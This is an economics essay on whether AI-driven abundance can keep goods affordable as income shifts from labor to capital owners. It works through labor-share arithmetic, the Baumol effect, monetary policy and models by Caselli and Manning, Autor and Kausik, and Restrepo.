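# Can AI-driven abundance keep goods affordable for most people even if returns to capital concentrate among owners?

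## How wages, prices and ownership determine what people can afford

AI-driven abundance is the prospect of an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) and robots produce far more goods and services than people do today, at a far lower cost per unit. Many economists and technologists who take this prospect seriously also expect more of the resulting income to go to the owners of data centers, robots and the firms that run them, and less to workers. They disagree about how this would affect ordinary households. Lower prices might more than make up for workers' smaller share of income, or wages might fall faster than prices, leaving people who live on wages able to buy less even as the economy produces more.

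At issue is affordability, meaning a household's real income: what its money income can buy. Money income comes from wages, from assets (dividends, interest, rent, business profits) and from transfers, the income or services that a government gives to households without work in return. So

$$\text{real income} = \frac{\text{wages} + \text{income from assets} + \text{transfers}}{\text{price of the household's own basket}}$$

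where the basket is whatever this particular household buys, in the proportions in which it buys it. The real wage is the narrower idea of what an hour or a year of work can buy.

Whether a household can afford more depends on how both its income and prices change. For example, a household might receive $50,000 in wages, $4,000 from assets and $6,000 in transfers, and spend it all. If its wages fall by a fifth, its income drops from $60,000 to $50,000. If the same basket of goods now costs $45,000, the household can buy about 11% more than before, and its real wage has risen even though its nominal wage has fallen. If the basket costs $54,000, the household can buy about 7% less.

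### Labor's share and labor's income

For the economy as a whole, economists divide national income into a labor share, the fraction paid for work, and a capital share, the fraction paid to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. People often treat a falling labor share as if it meant falling wages. It need not, because the share is a fraction of a total that may itself be growing. The arithmetic is easiest to see with output measured in constant prices, so that a bigger number means more goods:

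| | Output | Labor share | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Output triples, share halves | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| Output grows by half, share halves | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |

The labor share falls by the same amount in both of the lower rows, but workers can buy 50% more than before in one and 25% less in the other. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (Cunningham, 2026) makes a related point about an imagined economy where the output of nearly every good doubles each year. We can infer little about how much that economy is producing from how its income is divided between labor and capital.

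The general rule follows directly. Workers' total income is the labor share $s$ times output $Y$, so it rises only if $s_1Y_1 > s_0Y_0$, which is to say

$$\frac{Y_1}{Y_0} > \frac{s_0}{s_1}.$$

If labor's share of income falls, total wages rise only if output grows by a factor greater than the old share divided by the new one. For example, if the share falls from 60% to 30%, output has to more than double.

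Whether workers come out ahead depends heavily on how fast their share of output falls. If the share halved over twenty years, output would have to grow by more than 3.5% a year for their income to rise, and if it halved over ten, by more than 7.2%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. At 4–5% growth, a halving over ten years would reduce workers' income from 60 to between 44 and 49. Moll and Imas do not forecast such a halving, but the calculation shows that growth could be very fast by recent standards and still too slow to keep workers' income from falling.

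Part of owners' income is an ordinary return on equipment that any competitor could also buy. Another part comes from the markup, the ratio of a good's price to the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that can make another unit for 10 dollars and sells it for 12 has a markup of 1.2. If AI cuts the cost to 5 dollars and the price stays at 12, the markup doubles to 2.4 and the whole saving goes to the firm's owners. A third part goes to holders of a fixed factor, an input such as land whose supply investment cannot readily expand. When richer buyers compete for the same number of city lots, they mostly drive up the price. Markups and land prices therefore affect both the cost of a household's basket and, if the household owns shares or land, its income.

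### A test of the rule on a published scenario

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *What will our economic future look like?*, which projects the economy in 2030. It describes a modest scenario, in which AI matters about as much as the internet did, a substantial one, and an extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work, GDP is 32% larger and unemployment is close to 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that labor's share of income in this scenario falls from about 60% to 45.2%, while capital's rises to 54.8%.

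By the rule, workers break even if output is 60/45.2, or about 1.33, times what it would have been without AI. The actual figure is 1.32. So if the labor share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group end up with about half a percent less income than they would have had, while practically all of the extra output goes to owners, whose income is some 80% higher.

The comparison is with a 2030 without AI, in which the economy would also have grown, so workers can still be better off than they are today. With ordinary growth of 2% a year for four years, the same workers would have between 7 and 8% more than at the start. People arguing about AI and living standards can easily confuse these two baselines.

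If fewer people work, the average wage can rise even when total wages stay flat, and Anthropic's public site shows average wages rising in every scenario. The State of AI, a website that reviewed the underlying paper, reports that this result depends on a generous assumption about how easily the economy can add capital. Anthropic's economists reasoned that this capital is mostly compute, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. When they halved the assumed responsiveness of capital supply, GDP in the extreme scenario was 21.3% higher than without AI, but the average wage was 9.2% lower. Even in the substantial scenario, the average wage was 1.6% lower.

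*Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Fortune, 2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from the supply side alone, without accounting for whether people who have lost their wages can still spend. A widely read essay by Citrini, published in February 2026, built a dystopia on that worry, with output rising while demand collapsed. The economist Basil Halperin disagreed in a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), arguing that income equals output, so the money has to go to somebody. His host, David Beckworth, added that Alex Imas had tested the story in several formal models and could make demand collapse, for instance because owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but only under extreme assumptions. Halperin's identity seems right, but it only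 rules out income vanishing. There could still be a slump while spending shifts from one group to another, and the identity doesn't determine which group ends up with the goods.

### Whose wage, whose basket

The rule applies to workers' total income, which can barely change while individual incomes rise or fall sharply. In all three scenarios in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cognitive wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, and other wages grow faster. In the extreme scenario, white-collar employment falls by more than 20%. An accountant could lose most of her income while an electrician earns more than ever.

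What people can afford also depends on what they buy. Suppose the price of everything except rent halves, rent stays the same, and two households each lose 25% of their money income. One used to spend 30% of its budget on rent. Its old basket is now 35% cheaper, so it gains about 15% in real terms. The other spent 60% on rent, so its basket is only 20% cheaper and it loses about 6%. Jang, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, expects software to become almost free while housing stays expensive, but thinks that in wealthy countries a collapse in the cost of most other things would easily make up for slightly more expensive food and housing. That is plausible for the first household. The second already loses with rent unchanged, and any increase in rent would add to its loss.

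Output is also harder to measure in a real economy than in a table that sets it at 300. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP is a poor single measure of prosperity when technology is changing fast. One reason is that statisticians weight goods by what people currently spend on them, so a good that has become almost free counts for little, however much more of it there is. In an economy with new medicines and near-free software, households might have gained more than real GDP shows, or less if the growth is mostly in things they don't buy.

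### What "falling prices" can mean

Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), has said that "AI is going to make almost everything cost less." He has also promised to deliver 2% inflation, which means average prices rise every year. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes both statements. The statements are compatible only if "cost less" means less relative to people's incomes.

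A central bank steers the general level of money prices, while technology mostly determines prices relative to one another and to incomes. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin illustrates this with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. In a numerical version of this example, every firm starts out charging 100 dollars, and then the one firm's costs halve. If the other firms leave their prices alone, that firm charges 50 dollars and the average price falls to 99.50. If the central bank keeps the average at 100, the other 99 firms charge about 100.50 and the productive firm 50.25. Its product costs half as much as the others either way. Money wages are also about half a percent higher when the average price is kept stable, so a worker can buy the same things in both cases.

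The same holds for a whole economy. Jang reports Beckworth's proposal for a future in which AI raises real output by 6% a year. The central bank would keep total money income growing at 4% a year, so prices would fall by about 2% a year. Under a 2% inflation target, money income would have to grow by about 8% a year. Real income grows by 6% in both cases, but part of the gain comes through falling prices under Beckworth's rule, while all of it comes through higher wages and dividends under the inflation target.

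Current policy tends to favor higher money incomes over lower prices. When productivity growth pulls inflation below target, a central bank that follows a standard rule lowers its interest rate, as the Chicago Fed explains, and this pushes prices back up. A productivity boom therefore tends to show up in relative prices. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) finds that industries with unusually strong productivity growth have seen relative declines in producer price inflation. People could therefore get richer even if the general price level never falls.

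Beckworth prefers lower prices partly because he thinks that forcing prices up in a fast-growing economy would take so much new money that it would risk asset bubbles. The economist George Selgin, whose book *Less Than Zero* (1997) influenced the proposal, points to 1873–1896, when prices fell by nearly 30% while output and real wages rose. The St. Louis Fed's *Deflation and Economic Growth* (1998) likewise concludes from US history that the economy can flourish while prices decline. But the Cato Institute's *Macro Musings Podcast George Selgin* describes a consensus, shared by Ben Bernanke, that deflation from any cause can set off a spiral of falling demand. Falling prices also increase the real burden of fixed debts such as mortgages unless money incomes keep growing.

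In conversations reported by Jang, Beckworth also makes a larger claim, that letting prices fall would spread the gains of AI to everyone automatically, without a new tax. This is much harder to accept. Suppose labor's share of income shrinks by 3% a year in the economy growing 6% a year. Workers' total money income then grows by about 1% a year under Beckworth's rule and about 5% under the inflation target, but in real terms it grows by a little under 3% in both cases. The rule does not change how income is split between workers and owners. Jang recognizes the problem: "You cannot buy discounted products with money you do not have." Halperin thinks monetary policy can avoid making an AI transition worse, but that taxes and spending should handle distribution.

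### More than today, or as much as the owners

In the earlier example of an economy whose output triples, workers' income rises from 60 to 90 and owners' income from 40 to 210. Workers can buy 50% more than before, but owners' income has gone from two thirds of workers' income to more than twice as much. Affordability has improved while equality has worsened, and much of the public argument consists of some people citing the workers' gain and others citing the owners'. Inequality can also reduce affordability, since owners with 210 to spend may outbid workers for land and so raise the price of the workers' basket. But that effect needs its own evidence beyond a wide gap in incomes.

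The likelihood of each row in the table depends on how much human work machines take over. Under partial automation, machines do many tasks, but some essential ones still need people. If a clinic's machines handle diagnosis, records and billing but every patient still needs a nurse, cheaper machines let the clinic treat more patients until nurses become the bottleneck, the input that limits total output. Employers then compete for nurses, whose pay can rise. Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly a third of the work, is still partial automation.

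Full automation means that machines can do every task that people are paid for. The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this sense. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2026) summarizes his finding that growth in this economy depends on computing resources rather than human labor. People may still have jobs, but no employer has reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work equally well. If that cost falls from 20 dollars an hour to 2, the ceiling on the wage falls with it. A worker whose wage falls from 20 dollars to 2 can buy as much with it as before only if the goods they buy also become ten times cheaper.

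If labor's share of income fell from 60% to 6%, output would have to grow more than tenfold for workers' total income to rise. If the share fell to 1%, output would have to grow more than sixtyfold. As the share approaches zero, the required growth rises without limit, and what a household can afford depends increasingly on the assets it owns and the transfers it receives.

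## The case that cheap output will raise most people's living standards

Labor's share of income may not shrink toward zero as long as some essential work still needs people, and the economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University thinks it could even rise. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), he argues that if AI takes over a job, workers are better off if it is much better at that job than they are. A machine that works far more cheaply than a person makes its product nearly free. Buyers then spend the money they save on things machines still do badly, which are mostly done by people.

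### Farms, computers and corn chips

Farming employed 80–90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now. Machines took nearly all of these jobs, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher than in 1790. Labor still receives about two-thirds of national income, rather than most of it going to the machines' owners, and companies that make farm machinery, such as John Deere, are a tiny part of the economy.

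A 25-fold rise over some 230 years is about 1.4% a year, and farm machinery was only one of its causes. The history still shows that a country can lose most of its jobs to machines while workers as a group get much richer. It is weaker evidence of how the laborers who lost those jobs fared, or of what would happen if a similar change took twenty years.

Computing is a more recent example. A person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. Benjamin Jones estimates that a phone can do 500 billion such multiplications in that minute, using electricity that costs about one five-thousandth of what a typical worker earns in the same time. Computers are now everywhere, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP, and households spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computing. If computers had become only slightly cheaper than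 clerks, businesses would have had to spend far more on them to get the same work done.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds the same pattern in information technology's share of income, which has stayed below 5% since the mid-1980s. According to the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he also points out that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout. So the owners of computers did not get most of the national income, but nearly free computation did not make everyone rich quickly either.

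Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. If each bag takes a pound of corn, free corn would lower the price by 2.5%, to $3.90. That $3.90 pays for trucking, storage, processing, packaging and shops, which all still take a lot of human labor. Benjamin Jones says large markups are not the reason for the gap, but he doesn't break down the $3.90, and some of it must go to rent, fuel and profit as well as wages.

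### How the Baumol effect works

When productivity grows faster in one kind of work than in another, the kind with slower growth becomes relatively more expensive, even if nobody doing it has become worse at the job. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half making radios and half cutting hair. Each worker produces ten radios or ten haircuts a day and earns $200, so a radio and a haircut each cost $20. Then new machines, so cheap that we can ignore their cost, let each radio worker make 100 radios a day.

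Radio factories can now afford to pay more. Barbers could work there instead, so barbershops have to raise pay too or lose their staff. Say pay in both trades settles at $400 a day. A radio now costs $4 and a haircut costs $40. A haircut used to cost as much as one radio and now costs as much as ten, even though barbers work as fast as before.

People want more radios at this price, though probably not ten times as many. If they buy twice as many, 1,000 a day instead of 500, ten workers can make them. The other 40 radio workers become barbers, which brings the total to 90 barbers providing 900 haircuts a day. People earn $40,000 a day in total and spend $4,000 of it on radios and $36,000 on haircuts. Radios have fallen from half of all spending to a tenth, and four out of five radio jobs have disappeared. Yet the 100 workers have twice as many radios and 80% more haircuts than before.

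People often call this "Baumol's cost disease" because they notice that haircuts have become expensive. But anyone who earns the higher wage is better off, since a day's pay still buys ten haircuts and now buys 100 radios instead of ten. Someone who lives on a fixed $200 a day, however, can now buy only five haircuts. The Baumol effect helps people who sell work whose productivity grows slowly, and it hurts people who have to buy that work without a rising income.

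The happy ending also depends on radio workers being able to become barbers, and on no machine learning to cut hair.

Automating part of a job can also raise the pay of the people who do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Charles Jones notes that there are more radiologists today, and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and if AI takes over three-quarters of a job's tasks, the remaining quarter can become more valuable. However, Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall once cars can do the whole job.

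### How much cheaper can a basket get?

Suppose a household spends $100, half of it on things that AI makes 90% cheaper and half on things whose prices stay the same. The first half now costs $5 and the second still costs $50, so the basket costs $55, or 45% less. With the same money income, the household can buy about 82% more.

If AI made the first half completely free, the basket would still cost $50. In general, if a fraction $a$ of the basket gets cheaper by a fraction $d$, the new cost is

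$$1 - a\,d \;\geq\; 1 - a,$$

so the saving can never be larger than $a$, the part of the basket that AI affects. Here it cannot exceed 50%, however good the machines become. Going from 90% cheaper to free saves only another $5. Making the other half of the basket 20% cheaper would save $10.

Charles Jones calculates that unlimited free software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its GDP.

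The bound also limits how large a fall in income cheap goods can make up for. In the first example, the household breaks even if its money income falls by 45%. If its income falls by 60%, it is worse off even when half of its old basket is free. The Baumol effect can reduce the saving further. If the second half of the basket becomes 20% more expensive while the first half gets 90% cheaper, the whole basket costs $65, and the saving shrinks from 45% to 35%.

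These figures assume the household keeps buying the same basket, but people change what they buy. A family that replaces a paid tutor with a nearly free AI tutor moves tutoring from the expensive half of the basket to the cheap half. Large gains would have to come mainly from AI providing more things that used to need a person's time. But when AI can do the tutoring, human tutors are no longer a bottleneck, which removes the reason to expect their pay to rise.

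### Where the argument stops working

Benjamin Jones says his argument weakens or fails in three situations, one of which is when AI is only slightly better than people. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $95. If competition pushes the price down to cost, buyers save $5, and $95 that used to be the worker's pay goes to the machine's owner. If the machine does the task for $1, buyers save $99, which they can spend on other people's work, and only $1 goes to the owner. The worker loses the job in both cases. Jones expects AI's advantage to be large wherever it works at all, because computers are fast and electricity costs much less than wages.

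His earlier research with X. Liu gives a more general version of this. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarizes that research as showing that the capital share rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when they get better at tasks they already do. So workers' share depends on which happens faster.

The historical record is less comforting than the farming story suggests. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, the US private business sector would have missed about 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital). The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT's research tool to identify the automated tasks, a step they call heroic. If it is about right, most of the gains came from machines spreading to new tasks, which is the process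 that pushes up the capital share. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), this spread outweighs the Baumol effect and the capital share grows, even when the economy needs every task and more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another.

Workers can still be better off with a smaller share of income if output grows fast enough. Benjamin Jones describes a rising labor share as the limiting case of very good AI, but that outcome depends on machines improving a great deal at some tasks while leaving enough of the others to people.

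He also worries about how fast the change could happen. In the radio example, 40 people changed trades instantly. A real worker may have spent twenty years getting good at the old job and may be worse at the new one. If jobs disappear quickly, there may be no new one nearby. English farm laborers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work.

The last case is full automation, which he thinks is still far off, partly because people would have to want robots to serve them in almost everything. Without any bottleneck tasks, spending would not shift back toward human work. Products would be very cheap, and the owners of the machines would receive nearly all the income.

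He suggests in a footnote that even then, most people's standard of living might not fall. A shoemaker competing with a shoe machine would earn much less per pair, but if machines also made everything else, the things the shoemaker buys would be cheap too. He therefore sees extreme inequality, more than absolute poverty, as the main economic threat of full automation.

This is possible only if prices fall across nearly the whole basket. Suppose the shoemaker's earnings and all prices except rent fall by 90%, while rent, which used to take 30% of the budget, stays the same. The old basket now costs 37% of what it did, so the shoemaker, with 10% of the old income, can buy only about 27% of it.

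### Abundance without wages

Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI models and humanoid robots, expects this kind of automation within ten years and welcomes it. He predicted in July 2026 that "money won't matter in 2036" (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He reasoned that people want money to buy food, housing, transport and entertainment, and will not need it once robots and AI provide more than anyone could consume. He expects AI to exceed all human intelligence combined in roughly five years and eventually to do every job better than any person. Work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when the shop sells better ones.

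Asked how people without jobs would live, Musk predicted a "universal high income", which he thinks the US Treasury could provide by sending people checks. He conceded that the transition would be rough and that a world war or a massive pandemic could prevent it.

In September, Musk repeated the forecast in a milder form. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports the remark in its title. At the White House on September 29, he called an age of abundance with a universal high income the likeliest result. He added that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a reporter then called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk replied that jobs have always changed. His reply does not fit well with his own prediction that there will be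 no work that machines do badly. It would be a reasonable answer from Benjamin Jones, who expects people to move into such work.

Musk gives no model or calculation for the date. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his optimism also suits his business interests. His predictions of a universal high income and of money becoming irrelevant are also hard to reconcile, because nobody would need a high income if money stopped mattering. For money to become irrelevant, nearly everything in the basket would have to be free, including whatever people now find hardest to afford. A universal income requires much less, because it can work while some things still have a price.

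Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and OpenAI investor, agreed with Musk's prediction but wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla had given his reasons two years earlier in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*. He argued that AI will make almost all expertise nearly free, from oncology to structural engineering, and that robots will make most physical labor very cheap. He suspects that someone earning $40,000 in that future will be able to buy substantially more than someone earning $300,000 can today.

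Khosla has since made a similar guess with a date, suggesting to Fortune (2026) that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or perhaps only $10,000, might buy much more than $100,000 does now. For $10,000 to buy even as much as $100,000, the whole basket of goods and services would have to become 90% cheaper. If a fifth of the basket kept its present price, that part alone would cost $20,000. His figures therefore depend on housing, health care and education all becoming far more affordable, which he expects.

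They also leave open where the $10,000 would come from. In the same interview, Khosla said that about $15 trillion of US GDP is pay for labor and that most of it will go away. In his 2024 essay, he allows that average incomes could rise while the median, the income of the person in the middle, falls. People in rich countries might still live better as the gap between them widens, but he says much of this depends on policy and thinks a basic income could become crucial. A slide in Khosla Ventures' *AI Dystopia or Utopia* (2025) describes redistribution as "a choice in a deflationary economy".

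Benjamin Jones, Musk and Khosla all expect cheap output to raise living standards, but Jones differs from the other two on where people's income will come from. In his main argument, people can pay for things because employers still need them, and the market raises their wages without anyone deciding to share. In Musk's and Khosla's forecasts, most people have little or nothing to sell and can pay only if a government gives them income or services. Khosla says this openly, while Musk treats the transfer as something that will follow from abundance.

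According to a Princeton summary (2026), simulations by Jones and Tonetti show that if machines eventually take over every task, income grows without limit within about two centuries while the labor share goes to zero. If people permanently keep some tasks, long-run growth is slower and the capital share falls. Full automation therefore produces the most income but pays the smallest share of it as wages. Charles Jones takes some comfort from how much income would then be available to redistribute.

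## Why workers as a group gain in standard competitive models

Households would depend less on redistribution if wages kept rising even as labor's share of income fell. Several economists have shown that wages do rise in simple models of a competitive economy, at least in total or on average across workers. Caselli and Manning gave one very general proof in *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), where they asked whether better technology could lower the average wage, or even every wage at once. They objected that most people who predicted this had no model that made their assumptions explicit.

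Caselli and Manning make four main assumptions. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Competition is perfect, so firms charge no markup over cost. The interest rate is the same whatever the technology. Rich and poor households buy goods in the same proportions, so one price index fits everyone. Under this last assumption, technology can affect workers differently only through their wages, so the model leaves out the problem of a household that spends 60% of its budget on rent. They also compare economies only after investment has settled, and do not model the change from one technology to another.

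In an earlier version of Caselli and Manning (2019), better technology always raises the real wage of at least one type of worker. It raises the average real wage if investment goods, such as machines and software, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. It raises every wage if workers can move freely between occupations, because relative wages then stay fixed. The published version is slightly more cautious and calls it "unlikely" that new technology would lower all wages.

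The first result is weak because the workers who gain could be a small group. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose, and that employers might not want some of them at any wage. The third result applies to people choosing an occupation at the start of their careers, so it does not cover those who lose one mid-career. The second result matters most for average living standards, and most of the data Caselli and Manning cite meet its condition, since investment goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods.

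The core of this argument predates both economists' papers. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who began by asking what had happened to horses. Their numbers fell soon after demand for them did, but the number of people does not adjust in this way. Simon treated labor as the one input that investment cannot expand. Under that assumption, labor stays scarce as machines multiply, and wages rise.

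### The proof with a single good

The proof is short if the economy makes only one good, which people can either eat or use as a machine. Let $L$ be the number of workers, $K$ the stock of machines and $\theta$ the level of technology. Each machine costs its owner interest $r$ and depreciation $\delta$. Under constant returns and perfect competition, workers receive whatever output remains after paying for the machines:

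$$wL = F(L, K, \theta) - (r+\delta)K.$$

If technology improves, total wages change by

$$L\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial K} - (r+\delta)\right)\frac{dK}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} > 0.$$

The bracket is zero because firms buy machines until the last one adds just enough output to cover its cost. That leaves only the first term, which is the extra output from the same inputs, and workers receive all of it.

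Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with machines worth 400. Interest and depreciation come to 10% of the machines' value, so owners receive 40 and workers 60. A better technology then lets the same workers and machines produce 110. Another machine would now add 13% of its value to output each year, so firms buy more until an additional machine would add only 10%. If they buy machines worth 200, which add 23 to output, the economy produces 133. Owners receive 60 and workers 73. Labor's share has fallen from 60% to 55%, but workers can buy 22% more.

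### What would reverse the result

The gain depends on someone supplying those extra machines at the old rate of return. If savers supply none, the stock stays at 400 and each machine earns 13%. Owners then take 52 of the 110, which leaves workers with 58, less than they started with. In general, when the interest rate can change,

$$L\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} - K\frac{dr}{d\theta},$$

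so total wages fall if the higher return on existing machines costs more than the new technology adds.

Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology should raise the interest rate. In standard models, the rate depends on how patient people are and how fast the economy grows, and growth is zero in the settled economies they compare. Their argument is less reassuring for AI, which could raise growth for decades and, in the same models, raise interest rates too. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, Ben Moll says that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo overturn the result by making the supply of capital less responsive. The average wage in Anthropic's extreme scenario is also sensitive to how responsive that supply is.

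A fixed factor other than labor can also reverse the result. If production needs land as well, the proof shows only that the total of wages and land rents rises. In the example, workers and landowners would together gain 13, so if rents rose by 15, wages would fall by 2. Caselli and Manning give the example of robots that need a rare earth, where the owners of the rare earth might collect the benefit. The result still holds with constant markups, but if new technology lets firms raise their markups, the extra profit can come out of wages.

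With several goods, the average wage can fall even at a constant interest rate. In an example by Caselli and Manning, one group of workers builds machines and another uses them to make consumer goods. A new technology makes machines more useful to the second group but does not help the first to build them. The supply of machines cannot grow, so their price rises. Machine builders and machine owners gain, while the average wage can fall. AI would resemble this example if demand for data centers kept exceeding the capacity to build them, but not if AI and robots also made chips and data centers cheaper.

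### Whether labor's share is too high

Caselli and Manning show that wages can rise while labor's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling share has helped raise wages.

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labor's share of output. Suppose the amount of machinery per worker is fixed. If people still did every task by hand, they would receive all of the output, but output might be only 50 per worker. If machines did some tasks, output per worker might be 130 and labor's share half, for a wage of 65. If machines did nearly everything, output per worker might be 200 but labor's share only 20%, for a wage of 40. The wage is highest at a labor share between these extremes. Autor and Kausik prove that, with perfect competition and constant returns to scale, that share depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

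They then compare labor's actual share with the wage-maximizing level, using data for the US from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other industrialized countries from 1995 to about 2021. Labor's share is above that level in all twelve. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%. The US share fell by about 0.1% a year, which would have added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual wage growth. That is 16% of US real wage growth over the period, and most of the rest came from higher productivity and more capital. Labor's share rose slightly in the other countries, and this slowed wage growth there by about 6%, they estimate.

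The estimates seem less reliable than the theorem. In the simplest version of the equation behind them, the effect of labor's share on output depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the units. If each hour of work uses $200 of capital, the logarithm is 5.3. With a labor share of 60%, a 1% fall in the share then raises wages by 2.2%. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is −1.6, and the same fall in the share lowers wages by about 2%. The real effect cannot depend on the choice of units. The equation gives different answers because it holds productivity constant while machines take over tasks, and what "constant" means changes with the units, so the 16% seems to depend largely on a convention.

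Autor and Kausik assume that labor's share falls because of better technology or more capital. If it falls instead because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital and also finds that better AI raises wages. In its model, better AI lowers wages only if firms can substitute AI for labor far more easily than standard estimates imply. However, those estimates come from partly automated economies and would not hold under full automation.

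### Wages when machines can do every job

Caselli and Manning's method stops working at full automation. If firms could build robots identical to people, labor would no longer be scarce. In their model, wages would fall to zero, and with perfect competition so would all prices. They call this "total abundance", but we can't work out what a wage would buy by dividing zero by zero.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gets a definite answer by keeping compute scarce. Compute here includes the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical work. The paper assumes that AGI eventually makes it possible to do any job with a finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit but is finite at any given time. Using compute for one task therefore means giving up what it could have produced elsewhere.

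Restrepo argues that even work that seems to need a human touch fits this definition, because enough compute can make up for the missing person. He imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the best human therapists, is available at any hour and never tires. Thompson and colleagues are not convinced that this works for every job. People watch sports partly because the athletes are human, and it is hard to say how much compute would replace that. They add that the objection may not matter much for growth, since output could grow without limit even if people kept some jobs.

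Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, it becomes endlessly more valuable. Possible examples are producing food and energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay the same size without holding back the rest of the economy or becoming endlessly more expensive. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

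Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. None of it is left entirely to people, as it might be if people and machines specialized like trading countries. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would barely grow while everything else multiplied. Energy would become so valuable that firms would gain by moving compute into producing it. Supplementary work never becomes valuable enough to force this shift, so people may remain the only ones doing some of it.

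The barbers in the radio example got a raise because nobody could replace them. Here a machine could, at some cost in compute, and that cost limits what a barber can earn. With a single type of worker whose job machines also do, total output becomes

$$Y = A(Q + cL),$$

where $Q$ is the stock of compute, $c$ is the compute needed to replicate one worker and $A$ is what one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, people and computers multiplied each other's output. Now their contributions simply add up, so more compute no longer makes a worker more productive. Each worker earns $Ac$, the value of the compute that the worker saves.

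Suppose a unit of compute produces goods worth $2 a year and replicating a worker takes 20,000 units. Each worker then earns $40,000. With 100 workers and 10 million units of compute, output is $24 million and labor's share is 17%. With a billion units, output is about $2 billion and labor's share is 0.2%, but each worker still earns $40,000 and can buy as much as before. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than the cost of replicating them, because firms would automate their work if they earned more.

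Better algorithms don't necessarily reduce these wages. If every task takes half as much compute, replicating a worker takes half as many units of compute, but each unit also produces twice as much. The worker's money wage may fall, but prices fall with it, so the real wage stays the same. A worker loses if machines improve more at that worker's best job than at other work in the economy.

Labor's share tends to zero in the long run, though this may take a long time. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at $10^{21}$ operations per second, based on 2023 data, and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the world's computers, and compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. This is a crude guide, because doing someone's job may take far less compute than simulating their brain.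 The economist Seth Benzell discusses the model with Andrey Fradkin in a podcast episode, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* He thinks there is a better than 90% chance that labor's share will fall very far within a century of AGI, to perhaps 5–20%, and a less than 10% chance that it will fall below 1%.

Wages also stop growing in *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines improve by accumulating data. When every task is hard to do without, the economy puts more effort into the tasks with little data, which are the ones people still do. By doing these tasks, people create the data that machines need to take them over.

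### The no-AGI zone

A wage that stops growing could still be higher than today's. Restrepo argues that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before AGI, because people could always go back to producing things the old way.

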